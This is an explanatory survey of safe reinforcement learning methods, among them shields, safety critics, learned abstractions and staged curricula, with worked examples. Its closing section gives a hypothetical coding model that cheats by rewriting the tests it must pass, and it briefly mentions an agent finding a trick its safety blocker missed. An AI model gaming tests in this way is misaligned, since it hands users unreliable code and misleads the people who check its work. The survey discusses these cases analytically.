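Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summed over all states s′ in g

For two states to share a group, each action must have the same cost in both states and the same chance of leading to each group. A program can then calculate a policy's expected cost from the groups alone, as long as the policy treats all states in a group alike.

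People can often find suitable groups of variables by tracing what influences the cost. They start with the variables that affect it directly, add whatever affects those, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. For a robot arm that can overheat, the group might contain only how often the motor has run in the past hour, and not the position of the object the arm is reaching for.

Other researchers use the term "abstraction" more loosely. Some abstractions list what could happen without giving probabilities, and those learned from data meet the two conditions only approximately. A neural network that outputs a single risk score serves the same purpose, but it is not an abstraction in the strict sense because it doesn't predict the next state.

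A full model of the environment would also predict rewards and everything that affects them. A cost function covers less than an abstraction, because it scores a step without showing what leads to it. A robot speeding towards a stairwell has zero cost until it falls. A program can compute a list of forbidden actions from an abstraction and a limit on risk. If the designer changes the limit, the program must compute a new list but can reuse the abstraction.

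### Distance and direction on a slippery grid

Suppose the robot moves on a grid, one square at a time. As on Frozen Lake, the floor is slippery: a move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If there is a hazard directly to the north, the risks are:

| Move | Chance of entering the hazard |
|---|---|
| North, towards the hazard | 0.8 |
| East or west, alongside it | 0.1 |
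| South, away from it | 0 |

An abstraction that records only the distance to a hazard groups together all squares next to a hazard. But moving north carries a risk of 0.8 if the hazard is to the north, 0.1 if it is to the east or west, and 0 if it is to the south, so the group fails the second condition. A program that learned a single risk estimate for the group, from equal numbers of all four kinds of square, would put the risk of every move at (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. It would then block every move if the risk limit were 0.2, and let the robot drive straight at the hazard if the limit were 0.3.

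On an open grid with one hazard, the abstraction needs only the distance and direction to the hazard. Together they give the robot's position relative to the hazard, and therefore the chance of each next relative position. If there is a wall or another hazard nearby, the abstraction has to include that too. It never needs the dock's position, which greatly reduces the number of states. A 20-by-20 grid has 160,000 combinations of robot and dock positions but only 400 positions for the robot alone.

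### Shields computed from a hand-written abstraction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), people write both the safety rule and the abstraction, and a program computes a shield from them before training starts. In one example, the agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank with a heater and must learn to save energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out regardless. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The abstraction covers the flows and the valve but not the energy use, which nobody knows in advance.

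The program treats the task as a game in which the environment may choose the worst flows that the abstraction allows. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, and the shield permits only actions guaranteed to lead to another such state. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve is safe only at 4 litres or more, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the agent may reopen it. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

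If the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do, and training starts from a state in which the agent can still keep to the rule, the shield prevents every violation during and after training, with any learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could turn it into a violation. But if the tank springs a leak that the abstraction doesn't allow for, the guarantee no longer applies. The program counts any such departure as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action from then on.

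Shielded agents broke no safety rules in grid worlds, a driving simulation and the Atari game Seaquest. Without a shield, the simulated car was still crashing at the end of training. Most shielded agents also learned faster. The grid worlds had exact abstractions, so the grid-world tests don't show how a shield performs when its designers have made a mistake.

This kind of shield is strict because it ignores probabilities. On the slippery grid, it would block moves alongside a hazard because a slip is possible, however unlikely. If the only route to the dock ran past a hazard, the robot would never get there.

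### AlwaysSafe and a known cost model

AlwaysSafe, an algorithm by Simão and colleagues, keeps expected cost within a limit but does not rule out every violation. People must specify more for it than for a shield, because its abstraction must include the correct probabilities and costs. The agent learns everything else, including the rewards.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork. The shortcut has a cost of 1 and the detour has a cost of 0. The dock is at the end of the shortcut in 90% of episodes and at the end of the detour in the rest. The robot can see where the dock is, earns 1 point for docking, and has a cost limit of 0.1. The dock's location doesn't affect cost, so the abstraction leaves it out.

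AlwaysSafe computes two policies. The abstract policy uses only the information in the abstraction, so it takes the shortcut in 10% of episodes wherever the dock is. This policy is certain to be safe, but the robot docks in only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of episodes. The detailed policy uses everything the robot can see. The best such policy takes the detour whenever the dock is there and takes the shortcut in one ninth of the other cases. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1, and the robot docks in 20% of episodes.

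To find that policy, the robot has to learn how often the dock is at the end of the shortcut. If the data only narrow this share to between 60% and 100%, an optimistic algorithm would assume 60% and take the shortcut in one sixth of the cases where it leads to the dock, for a true expected cost of 0.15. AlwaysSafe instead checks the detailed policy against the worst share that fits the data. If the policy fails, the algorithm lowers its internal limit until the policy passes, here from 0.1 to about 0.06. The robot then takes the shortcut in 10% of the cases where it leads to the dock, which is safe for any share and docks in 19% of episodes. If no detailed policy passes, the algorithm uses the abstract one.

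With an exact abstraction, AlwaysSafe has zero constraint violation regret with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of error, which the designer chooses. Simão and colleagues compared it with the optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues in 100 runs on each of three small tasks. AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit on all three. On a grid beside a cliff, the optimistic algorithm exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes and lost more reward than AlwaysSafe while learning.

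Two details weaken this evidence. On the cliff grid, every variable affected cost, so the abstraction had as many states as the task itself and people had to supply all of its dynamics. The experiments also used narrower margins of uncertainty than the proof requires, as Simão and colleagues state in their supplement. The guarantee therefore does not cover the runs that relied on the worst-case check, although they were safe in practice. Simão and colleagues left the question of how the algorithm would perform with an approximate abstraction for future work.

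### Inferring the model from experience

If nobody can write the abstraction, a program can build one from traces, which are records of the agent's observations and actions. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022), people still decide what the traces contain and supply the safety rule. Each observation in the paper's grid worlds gives the terrain type and which of the four neighbouring squares hold a pit, which is similar to the distance and direction in the example above.

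The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. The program then arranges the traces in a tree, where they share a branch as long as they are identical. It merges points in the tree if what follows them is statistically indistinguishable, and turns the counts into probabilities. For each action, it computes the agent's best chance of staying safe over the next two steps. The shield blocks any action whose chance is below 95% of the best action's.

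Next to a single hazard on the slippery grid, the chance of avoiding it is 0.2 when moving toward it, 0.9 when moving alongside it and 1 when moving away, so this shield would also block moving alongside. Where every move is risky, it would still allow at least the safest one. The program builds a new model and shield after every 1,000 episodes, 30 times in all.

There is no guarantee for the training period. The model is certain to become correct only with unlimited data, and as Tappler and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has to experience some violations before the program can learn what is unsafe. They tested 24 grids, in three designs and eight sizes, and plotted the violations at intervals without giving totals:

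- **Zigzag grids, with pits close to the direct route.** The shield made almost no difference on the three smallest. On the fourth, violations began to fall after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as long as without a shield. On the largest, the results still varied widely between runs at the end of training.
- **Grids with walls.** The shield again helped only on the larger ones. On the largest, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not managed this after 30,000.
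- **Grids with slippery shortcuts.** The shield made hardly any difference at any size, possibly because the best routes ran further from the pits.

On the walled grids, the shield helped when the learned model had fewer states than the grid had squares. On the three smallest of these grids, the model had slightly more states than the grid had squares, so it did not simplify the grid.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also build a model by merging similar points in a tree of traces. They assume that the outcome is fixed once the agent and the environment have both made their moves. They started with an algorithm that merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there is little data, so the algorithm would often have merged safe points with dangerous ones. They changed it to merge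 two points only if the same sufficiently long sequence of events has followed both.

The paper describes the method as requiring no prior knowledge of the system, but people still define the undesired behaviour and choose what the shield observes. For a simulated car, the shield observed the car's position on a coarse grid, its approximate heading and whether it had just hit a wall.

On all seven tasks, with 30 runs each, training with the dynamic shield led to the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour. On a car-racing task, it reduced them by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a small grid world with another moving robot, the reduction was only about a fifth, from 6,996 episodes to 5,623. The final policies trained with the shield in that grid world were also less safe, avoiding undesired behaviour in 73% of tests compared with 80% for those trained without a shield.

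### How a shield can keep its own model wrong

Waga and colleagues suspect that the shield blocked useful exploration in that grid world. The program learns its model from the agent's actions, which the shield controls, so the shield may keep the program from getting the data it needs to correct a mistake.

This affects only overestimates of risk. Suppose the risk limit is 0.2, and the program estimates the risk of an action after three attempts. If the true risk is 0.1, there is a 27% chance of at least one accident in three attempts (1 − 0.9³). The estimate is then at least one third, so the shield blocks the action. The agent never tries it again, so the estimate never changes, even though the true risk is well within the limit. The model groups similar situations together, so the shield also blocks the action in all of them. If the true risk is 0.5, there is a 12.5% chance of no accident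 in three attempts, in which case the shield wrongly permits the action. But the agent will soon have an accident, and the program can then correct the estimate.

Both systems that learn from traces reduce the problem by permitting actions the agent has never tried. Tappler and colleagues assume during training that an unknown action leaves the agent as safe as it was. They recommend the opposite assumption for the final shield, since exploration is over by then. Permitting unknown actions during training means the agent has to discover each new kind of danger by encountering it.

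The algorithm that Waga and colleagues adapted is guaranteed to find a correct model if its data include a certain set of traces. They point out that a shielded agent may never produce this set, however long it trains. They argue that the shield still becomes safe eventually if the agent keeps trying every permitted action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. The model is then correct for the permitted actions, all of which are safe. However, safe actions that the shield blocked by mistake may stay blocked.

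### Predicting the chance of failure

A safety critic skips the model and learns to predict danger directly. In *Learning to be Safe* by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), people only have to provide a signal that reports failures, such as a fall, and a practice task in which failures are tolerable. The critic is a neural network that learns from this practice and then protects the agent on the target task. For an action a in a state s, it estimates

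Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The agent picks only from actions that score below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest score.

The critic's score depends on what the agent does next. If the critic learned from an agent that acts at random, even a careful step would look dangerous because a reckless one might follow. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already restricting the agent. Discounting, by contrast, can make a dangerous step look safe. With γ = 0.7, a failure that is certain to happen seven steps later scores only 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow the step.

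They proved that every policy the agent tries on the target task keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold, but the proof rests on four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exactly right.
- The practice data cover every state and action that comes up later.
- A safe action is always available.
- Any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above a minimum.

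No neural network meets the first assumption exactly, and a new task will often break the second. The experiments did not rely on any of these assumptions.

On a simulated walk past lava pits, the agent fell into one about 1% of the time while learning the target task. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and roughly three times as often without the critic. With the critic, a robot hand rotating a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an agent without the critic learned the task better. These figures exclude failures during practice, when the agent has to reach dangerous states for the critic to learn about them.

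### Skills learned from past data

In *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022), the agent selects skills instead of raw motor commands. The system learns these skills from recorded data before training begins. People have to label every recorded step as safe or unsafe, and label whether it belongs to a successful attempt.

A neural network learns to turn a short list of numbers into a motor command, based on the current camera image and a summary of recent images. Its training makes safe commands likely and unsafe ones unlikely, so numbers near zero tend to produce safe commands. On a new task, the agent learns which numbers to choose within a range around zero. The designers set this range so that no more than a certain share of the recorded commands that fall within it are unsafe.

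In theory, some range contains only safe commands if a safe command always exists and the network has learned perfectly. But Slack and colleagues chose a range in which up to 15% of commands could be unsafe, because a narrower one would have restricted the agent too much.

SAFER was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. The table compares the average number of safety violations in 50,000 training steps for SAFER, ordinary learning from scratch, and an older method that learned its skills without unsafe examples.

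| Task | From scratch | Skills without unsafe examples | SAFER | SAFER's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 | 21% |
| 2 | 876 | 307 | 51 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,055 | 13 | 10 | 89% |
| 4 | 2,736 | 541 | 455 | 28% |
| 5 | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 | 54% |
| 6 | 756 | 932 | 7 | 83% |

On three of the six tasks, learning skills from good examples alone led to more violations than learning from scratch. A network trained without examples of unsafe commands isn't taught to rate them as unlikely. The differences between the two skill-based methods on tasks 3 and 4 are much smaller than the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. The method also needs data from past failures. Slack and colleagues warn that it may not learn the right constraints if nobody has unsafe examples or a way to simulate them.

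### Guarantees for safe exploration in 2026

Alshiekh and colleagues thought some approximate model of danger was unavoidable, because without one a program cannot determine which actions to block. More recent guarantees still depend on prior knowledge, though what people have to know has changed.

Instead of using a model, an agent can start from an existing policy, called a policy prior. Simão and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods with safety guarantees during learning generally assumed a safe starting policy and slowly expanded from it. *SafeExplorer* and *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, both from 2026, still rely on existing controllers or policies. A prior can guarantee safety only if it is reliable, and the recovery controller for the four-legged Ant was unreliable.

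*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-written model with a learned one that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent seeks out situations where the model is uncertain, but assumes the worst about safety. AlwaysSafe combines curiosity and caution in the same way, but it needs a known cost model. The paper proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof relies on regularity assumptions, which roughly mean that costs and dynamics must not change abruptly between similar situations. The edge of a stairwell would violate them. ActSafe also has a practical version that can learn from camera images, and the evidence for that version's safety comes from benchmark tests.

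Sampling-based methods need no model of danger. They test the current policy repeatedly and use the results to choose an update that should keep expected cost within the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared such a method with a Lagrangian one on two simulated robots. The Lagrangian method caused significant violations whether its penalty started at 0 or at 4. The sampling-based method violated the constraint less than 0.4% of the time during training with 10 samples per update, and never with 400.

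These figures refer to estimated average cost, not to single runs. Reaching this precision would also take a long time on real equipment. If each sample is a full run, 300 updates with 400 samples each would take 120,000 runs, or 83 days for a robot at one minute per run.

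## Combining human curricula with learned safety abstractions

Human-designed curricula and learned models of danger could each make up for a weakness in the other. The curriculum by Turchetta and colleagues needs somebody to build its interventions, and for many tasks nobody can list in advance the states that should trigger them. A program could learn these states from data, but the data have to include accidents, and the agent causes most of those before any model exists to protect it. A curriculum could let the agent have these accidents early, in conditions where they do little damage. The model learned from them could then protect the agent in the harder stages.

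### Learning protection where mistakes are harmless

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, took the idea from animals, which avoid some common dangers without having to learn about them. They split the agent into two neural networks. The policy network learns the task. The instinct network receives the same sensor readings along with the action the policy proposes, and produces an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out

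m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

so the policy has full control when m is 1 and the instinct has full control when m is 0.

Training the instinct takes two stages. First, a policy learns to drive to a goal in a simulated area without hazards. The researchers then freeze this policy and add 24 hazards. Since the policy has never encountered a hazard, it drives straight through them, which gives the instinct plenty of examples to learn from. At each step the instinct earns

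(1 − 100h) × m × 15 × progress towards the goal

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the agent gets 0.01 units closer to the goal. On safe ground, the instinct earns 0.15 if it leaves the policy alone and half as much if m is 0.5, so needless interference costs it reward. If it leaves the policy alone inside a hazard, it loses 14.85, which cancels 99 safe steps. The formula has an odd side effect: moving away from the goal inside a hazard earns a positive reward, because two negative numbers multiply. This probably matters little as long as the frozen policy keeps heading for the goal.

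The finished instinct guarded new, untrained policies on two other tasks: pressing the correct one of four buttons in an area with eight hazards, and crossing a field of 20 hazards to push a box to a goal. Across ten training runs on the button task, the median was 608 collisions in about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one per hundred episodes. Agents without an instinct collided far more often on both tasks, even if they had practised avoiding hazards on the original task, though the paper shows their totals only as plots. The guarded agents earned slightly less reward on the button task because they moved more carefully, and they sometimes got stuck when hazards blocked the way.

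The 608 collisions exclude those from the instinct's own training, which Grbic and Risi did not report. That training also lasted 64,500 episodes, with three times as many hazards and a policy that ignored them. Even one collision per episode would add 64,500 collisions, about a hundred times the number they counted. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but they would account for most of the harm if the instinct were trained on a real robot.

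In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) also began training in a setting where accidents are acceptable, such as a laboratory. The first agent, the guide, trained there without knowing the target task. It earned reward for the distance it moved at each step and had to keep its expected cost within a limit, so it learned to explore widely and safely. A second agent, the student, later learned the target task with the guide's help.

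People choose which sensor readings the guide receives. In the experiments, it received hazard readings but not goal readings, much as a safety abstraction leaves out the dock. Yang and colleagues proved that a guide that is safe in the laboratory is also safe on the target task if both tasks have the same actions, the laboratory's cost limit is no higher than the target's, and situations that look the same to the guide have the same expected future cost. A laboratory with a dry floor would break the last condition if the real floor is wet. The proof does not cover the student.

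### How the guide hands over control

The student earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose, and the size of this bonus depends on the Lagrange multiplier that penalises cost. The student therefore imitates the guide more closely while exceeding the cost limit, and can concentrate on the task once it is safe.

The guide can also take control directly. Yang and colleagues tested two rules for when it does so. Under linear decay, the guide's share of control falls steadily on a fixed schedule. Under the control switch, the student begins every episode, and the guide takes over after the first unsafe step and stays in control until the episode ends. This second rule needs no schedule because the guide helps less as the student makes fewer mistakes.

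They tried both rules on three simulated navigation tasks with cost limits of 5, 8 and 25 per episode, training ten agents on each. Average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks with the control switch, but exceeded it at some point on the two harder tasks with linear decay. The researchers suspect that linear decay gave the student too little practice early on.

Only one other method was safe throughout training, but it relied on an expert that had already learned the target task, and its student never became safe without the expert. In other tests, training was safe when the guide always acted, but the student did not learn a good, safe policy. A student that always acted for itself exceeded the limit early in training but became safe in the end.

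Starting the student from a pretrained policy, with no guide, did not make training safer. It clearly improved the final policy in only one case, on the easiest task, and sometimes made it worse. Most human-designed curricula carry skills forward in this way, so they may have the same problems.

The control switch reacts only after something unsafe has happened, so it can keep unsafe steps within a budget but cannot prevent them all. The evaluation also leaves out the guide's training. Yang and colleagues argue that one guide can serve many students, which makes its training negligible per student.

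### Staged flight training with a safety filter

In both systems, a person chooses where the protection is learned, but nobody arranges a series of practice tasks leading up to the target task. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Optimal Flight Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Pollack and van Kampen, 2020), from Delft University of Technology, combines a human-designed curriculum of this kind with SHERPA, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The paper is based on Pollack's master's thesis, *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control* (2019), which contains the details.

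SHERPA uses a rough model of the system to predict the range of states an action could lead to. It then searches for a backup plan, a series of actions that would return the system close to a state it has already visited, passing only through states known to be safe. If SHERPA finds a plan, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it checks another action or follows an earlier plan.

In the main experiment, the agent had to steady three weights connected by springs, one of which made the system unstable. The outer weight had to stay within a permitted range. The curriculum began with one weight, then added the second and the third. SHERPA's model allowed for errors of up to 25% in the properties of the springs and dampers. Pollack ran 25 trials of each of three kinds of training, all with the same amount of data:

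- **Direct training without SHERPA** caused many violations before the policy became stable.
- **Direct training with SHERPA** caused fewer, especially early on, but the agent learned more slowly. SHERPA often failed to find a backup plan in the ten tries it had.
- **The curriculum with SHERPA** caused considerably fewer violations than either. The final policies were about as accurate as those from unprotected training, but varied more.

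The curriculum helped partly by making SHERPA more effective. SHERPA bases its backup plans on the agent's current policy. By the third stage, that policy steadied the weights, so the predicted states stayed close together despite errors in the model, and a plan was easier to find. This is the most direct evidence that a curriculum and a model of danger can help each other. However, the comparison had no agent trained with the curriculum alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the curriculum. In another demonstration, a simulated quadrotor learned to control pitch first and then pitch and roll together, with a similar outcome.

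People had to supply SHERPA's model. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) instead uses system identification, in which a program estimates the model during training by fitting a linear model to the recorded states and actions. The program estimates the model's uncertainty from the remaining errors.

The simulated quadrotor learned to control yaw, roll, pitch and altitude one at a time, in that order, while an existing controller handled the rest. A fifth step converted the finished policy's commands into rotor speeds, with no further learning. A roll or pitch of more than 30 degrees counted as a crash. Direct training produced no stable policy in 170 seconds of simulated flight, and the quadrotor kept exceeding the 30-degree limit. With the curriculum alone, it still exceeded the limit while learning roll and pitch.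 With SHERPA active in those two stages, the quadrotor never exceeded the limit, but it learned less efficiently.

SHERPA needs a model before it can protect the agent. In the third stage of an experiment with springs and weights, the first estimate took 5.8 seconds, and nothing protected the system in the meantime. The agent had already been through two stages, so the program was evidently not reusing a model from them.

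De Buysscher and colleagues also found that SHERPA's interventions can lead to more interventions. The agent needs random noise in its actions, both to learn its policy and to estimate the model, but SHERPA's replacement actions contain none. Without that noise, the model's estimates become less certain and backup plans become harder to find, so SHERPA intervenes more often and removes still more noise. As a remedy, they suggest that SHERPA should account for the noise in its predictions, so that it can return actions that still contain some.

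The method has been shown to work only on linear systems whose movements do not affect one another. It is also slow, taking more than three hours on a 2013 laptop for 40 seconds of simulated flight.

### What people supply and what is missing

| System | What people supply | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grbic and Risi | A harmless practice task, separate sensors for hazards, the size of the penalty | Stages on the new task, and any withdrawal of the instinct |
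| Yang and colleagues | A safe place to practise, a cost signal, the choice of sensor readings for the guide | A series of practice tasks, and protection before the first unsafe step |
| Pollack and van Kampen | The order of the tasks, the safety limits, a rough model | A model learned from data |
| De Buysscher and colleagues | The order of the tasks, the safety limits, a controller for the other movements, rules for transferring the policy | A model that carries over from stage to stage |

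The last system comes closest to a full combination. Its learning agent needs to know only the number of states and actions, though the designers describe the whole system this way. But people needed approximate knowledge of the quadrotor to design the stages and transfer the policy, and the controller for the other movements came from a standard method that requires a model.

More recent work has improved parts of this approach. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *ProSh*, built a shield from a learned estimate of future cost. They proved an upper bound on expected cost during training that depends only on the estimate's accuracy.

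*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) shows how much it matters whether a safety model is trained before or during the agent's own training. The agent had to cross a map while avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, a school. It chose among options, which are sequences of actions selected as a unit, and a safety critic estimated how dangerous each option was. With a critic trained beforehand, the agent committed almost no violations. With a critic that learned during training, it committed 87% and 83% fewer than the two comparison methods that also solved the task consistently. The additional violations with the second critic are the harm that a curriculum would have to move to a safer setting.

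In a human-designed version of Prashant and Easwaran's method, people would choose the training scenarios and use the bounds on the violation rate to check the result.

### Three ways to join the parts

People would still build the rescue, such as a device that stops the robot and moves it back, but the learned abstraction would determine which states trigger it. Any guarantee would therefore depend on the abstraction being correct.

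The early stages of a curriculum supply the data for training the safety model. Grbic and Risi used a single harmless task for this purpose. A curriculum could add a mild version of each new hazard before the agent encounters the real one. The designer would then choose practice tasks partly for the data they give the model, and a task could be worth including even if the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

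**The student's advancement could also depend on the model's confidence.** Toonen and Simão advance a student once it has completed its current task safely often enough. This shows that the student can handle that task, but not that the model can recognise the dangers of the next one. A second test could hold the student back until the model has enough data about the situations in the next task.

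### A constructed algorithm

The following algorithm is a construction. It puts the three ideas together to show how they could work, and no experiment has tested it.

Suppose the robot has to cross the room with wet patches. The model describes each situation by the distance to the nearest patch, in three bands of 10 centimetres, and by the robot's speed (slow, medium or fast). There are four actions, so the model covers 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. For each one, it records how often the robot was on a patch one step later. If the robot was never on a patch after n attempts at a combination, the true risk is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence.

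1. **Prepare.** People write a series of rooms, build the rescue device and set a risk limit, here 1% per step.
2. **Collect harmless accidents.** In the first room, slippery plastic sheets take the place of the wet patches, and the robot has padding. It practises without the device while the program records every skid.
3. **Compute the trigger states.** A situation is a trigger state if any of the four actions has led to a skid there, or could still have a risk above 1%. The program checks all four because the student might choose any of them. Suppose the robot has tried each action 400 times at slow speed, 10 to 20 centimetres from a sheet, without a skid. The risk is at most 0.75%, so the device leaves the robot alone there. At fast speed it has tried each action only 50 times. The risk could be as high as 5.8%, so this is a trigger state even though nothing has gone wrong.
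4. **Practise under protection.** The student moves to a room with real patches and a penalty for each rescue.
5. **Fill the gaps.** Because the device blocks all practice in trigger states, the program sends the robot back to the plastic sheets to try the untested combinations there. A combination needs 299 attempts without a skid to pass.
6. **Decide whether to advance.** The student must have docked safely in several epochs, and the model must have enough data on at least 95% of the combinations that people expect in the next room. If only the student passes, the robot returns to step 5.
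7. **Correct mistakes.** If the robot skids in a situation that was not a trigger state, the program adds it to the set and the student goes back one room.

After the last room, the robot attempts the target task. The device stays on until rescues are rare enough to meet the condition under which Turchetta and colleagues proved eventual safety.

The amount of data is manageable only because the model is so simple. Testing all 36 combinations takes 36 × 299 = 10,764 attempts. But a limit of 1% per step is loose, because a robot that spends 20 steps near patches could skid in up to 18% of episodes. A limit of 0.1% would require 2,995 attempts per combination, or almost 108,000 in total. The algorithm also makes the robot too cautious in some situations. If an action's true risk is only 0.1%, there is still a 26% chance of at least one skid in 299 attempts, which would turn the situation into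 a trigger state.

### Hazards that the early stages leave out

Suppose a loose cable lies across the floor in the target room, and none of the practice rooms had one. If the model's description of a situation can include cables, the model has no data about this situation, so the device stops the robot. The robot is safe but may never reach the dock. If the description covers only speed and distance to a patch, the cable is indistinguishable from dry floor, on which the robot has driven thousands of times without trouble. The model then wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that the robot can safely drive there.

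The test in step 6 cannot detect the second kind of error, because it measures confidence only about situations the model can represent. More practice in the early rooms makes the model more confident without making it more accurate. People must therefore still choose what the model observes, as they did for the guide and the instinct.

A designer can reduce the danger by including a mild version of every hazard in an early stage. This conflicts with the guideline of adding one difficulty at a time, and it cannot cover hazards nobody has thought of.

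Familiar hazards can also become more dangerous as the student improves, for instance because it drives faster. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guide may provide no useful information if costs or the typical course of an episode change. A new arrangement of the same hazards seems to be less of a problem. Grbic and Risi trained an instinct among hazards in a regular grid, and it still worked when the hazards were scattered at random, although the agent's sensors detected hazards the same way in every task.

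### What a small gap costs

In the Lunar Lander experiment by Turchetta and colleagues, students without protection failed about 1,229 times each during training. Suppose a learned trigger set misses 1% of a student's entries into danger. If a protected student entered danger 1,229 times, about 12 entries would end in failure, more than seven times the 1.6 failures per student with the tuned curriculum and its hand-built funnels. To match the funnels, the learned set could miss at most 0.13% of entries.

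The true figure could be lower than 12. The student learns to avoid danger partly from the penalties for being rescued, so it may enter danger less often than an unprotected student. The program can also close a gap after the first failure there.

The number of failures could also be higher, for three reasons. First, an unprotected episode ends with its first failure, whereas a rescued student carries on and may enter danger again. If a student entered danger three times as often, the same gap would cause 37 failures. Second, a gap that covers 1% of the dangerous states may account for far more than 1% of the entries into danger if those states lie on the way to the goal. Third, if every guarded route carries a penalty for rescues, the student may come to prefer an unguarded shortcut, at least until it causes a failure. The Road Runner agent studied by Saunders and colleagues found a trick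 of this kind that its Blocker failed to recognise.

A set that misses only 1% must also be learned, which can itself cause failures. Suppose the program learns it from one unprotected student, who fails 1,229 times. The first protected student adds 12 failures, bringing the total to 1,241, which is worse than training a single student without protection. With two protected students, the total is about 1,250, compared with 2,458 for two students without protection. Over a hundred protected students, the average is about 25 failures each, still far above 1.6. The learned set can therefore compete with hand-built protection only if the failures used to learn it are much less harmful than real ones, or if nobody can build the protection by hand.

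### An experiment to separate the effects

The two flight-control studies each leave out a different comparison. Pollack did not test the curriculum without SHERPA in the main experiment, and De Buysscher and colleagues did not test SHERPA without the curriculum. Neither tested a different order of tasks. A decisive experiment would train four groups of agents, combining a human or random order of tasks with hand-built or learned protection. The table gives invented results, in harms per agent:

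| | Hand-built protection | Learned protection |
|---|---|---|
| Human order | 10 | 40 |
| Random order | 12 | 120 |

Here the human order prevents 2 harms with hand-built protection and 80 with learned protection. That would be strong evidence that a good order helps the model learn about danger. If the human order prevented 2 harms with either kind of protection, the curriculum and the model would work independently.

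Several details determine whether the comparison is fair:

- **Tasks.** All four groups practise the same tasks for the same number of steps and finish with the target. Six practice tasks can be arranged in 720 ways, so each random run should use a new order.
- **Learning the model.** The learned protection must start from nothing in the first task. If it were trained elsewhere beforehand, the order of the tasks could not affect what it learns.
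- **Counting harm.** The total includes every accident during pretraining, the tuning of the schedule and any runs that people discarded. Since several agents can share a pretrained model, the results should state the harm per agent for one, ten and a hundred agents.
- **Final tests.** Each agent also attempts the target task without protection, which shows whether it has learned the task.

A grid world would be a good place to start, because a program can calculate the exact risk of every action there. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* automatically generates a model from the simulated environment and computes a shield before training begins. This shield could serve as the hand-built protection, and comparing it with the learned protection would show exactly which dangers the learned one misses. But people couldn't build a shield this good for most real tasks,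 so the experiment should include a second version with deliberate mistakes, such as a guarded strip that is too narrow.

An experiment would need more than one task, because the effect of a curriculum varies so much between tasks and algorithms. Based on the margins of error Tomilin and colleagues measured, each group would need about 24 runs to get a margin of error of 10% of the average score, and more if harm varies more than scores do.

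Two more groups could train directly on the target task, one under each kind of protection. If they caused no more harm than the groups that followed a human-designed curriculum, and learned the task equally well, the curriculum would be unnecessary.

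## Whether the approach carries over to language models

Most of the learners described so far controlled robots, vehicles or game characters. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, which write text and code and can operate software tools. A program called a grader supplies the reward by scoring the model's attempts at each task. These attempts usually take place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, so a bad attempt wastes computing time but harms no one.

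Omi et al. and Tzannetos et al. also used language models, but they tested whether training in stages helps a model learn a difficult rule. Whether a curriculum makes a language model safer is a separate question, and to answer it, researchers must first decide what kind of harm the curriculum should reduce.

### Harm in an episode and habits learned from it

As with a robot trained in a simulator, the main danger is what the model will do after training. Suppose a coding model cheats in 50,000 of a million sandboxed attempts by rewriting the tests its code has to pass. Those cheats harm nobody, but if users then give the model ten million tasks and it cheats on 1% of them, they get 100,000 pieces of unreliable code. Halving the number of cheats in training helps only if it also makes the model less likely to cheat afterwards, so constraint violation regret is the wrong measure here.

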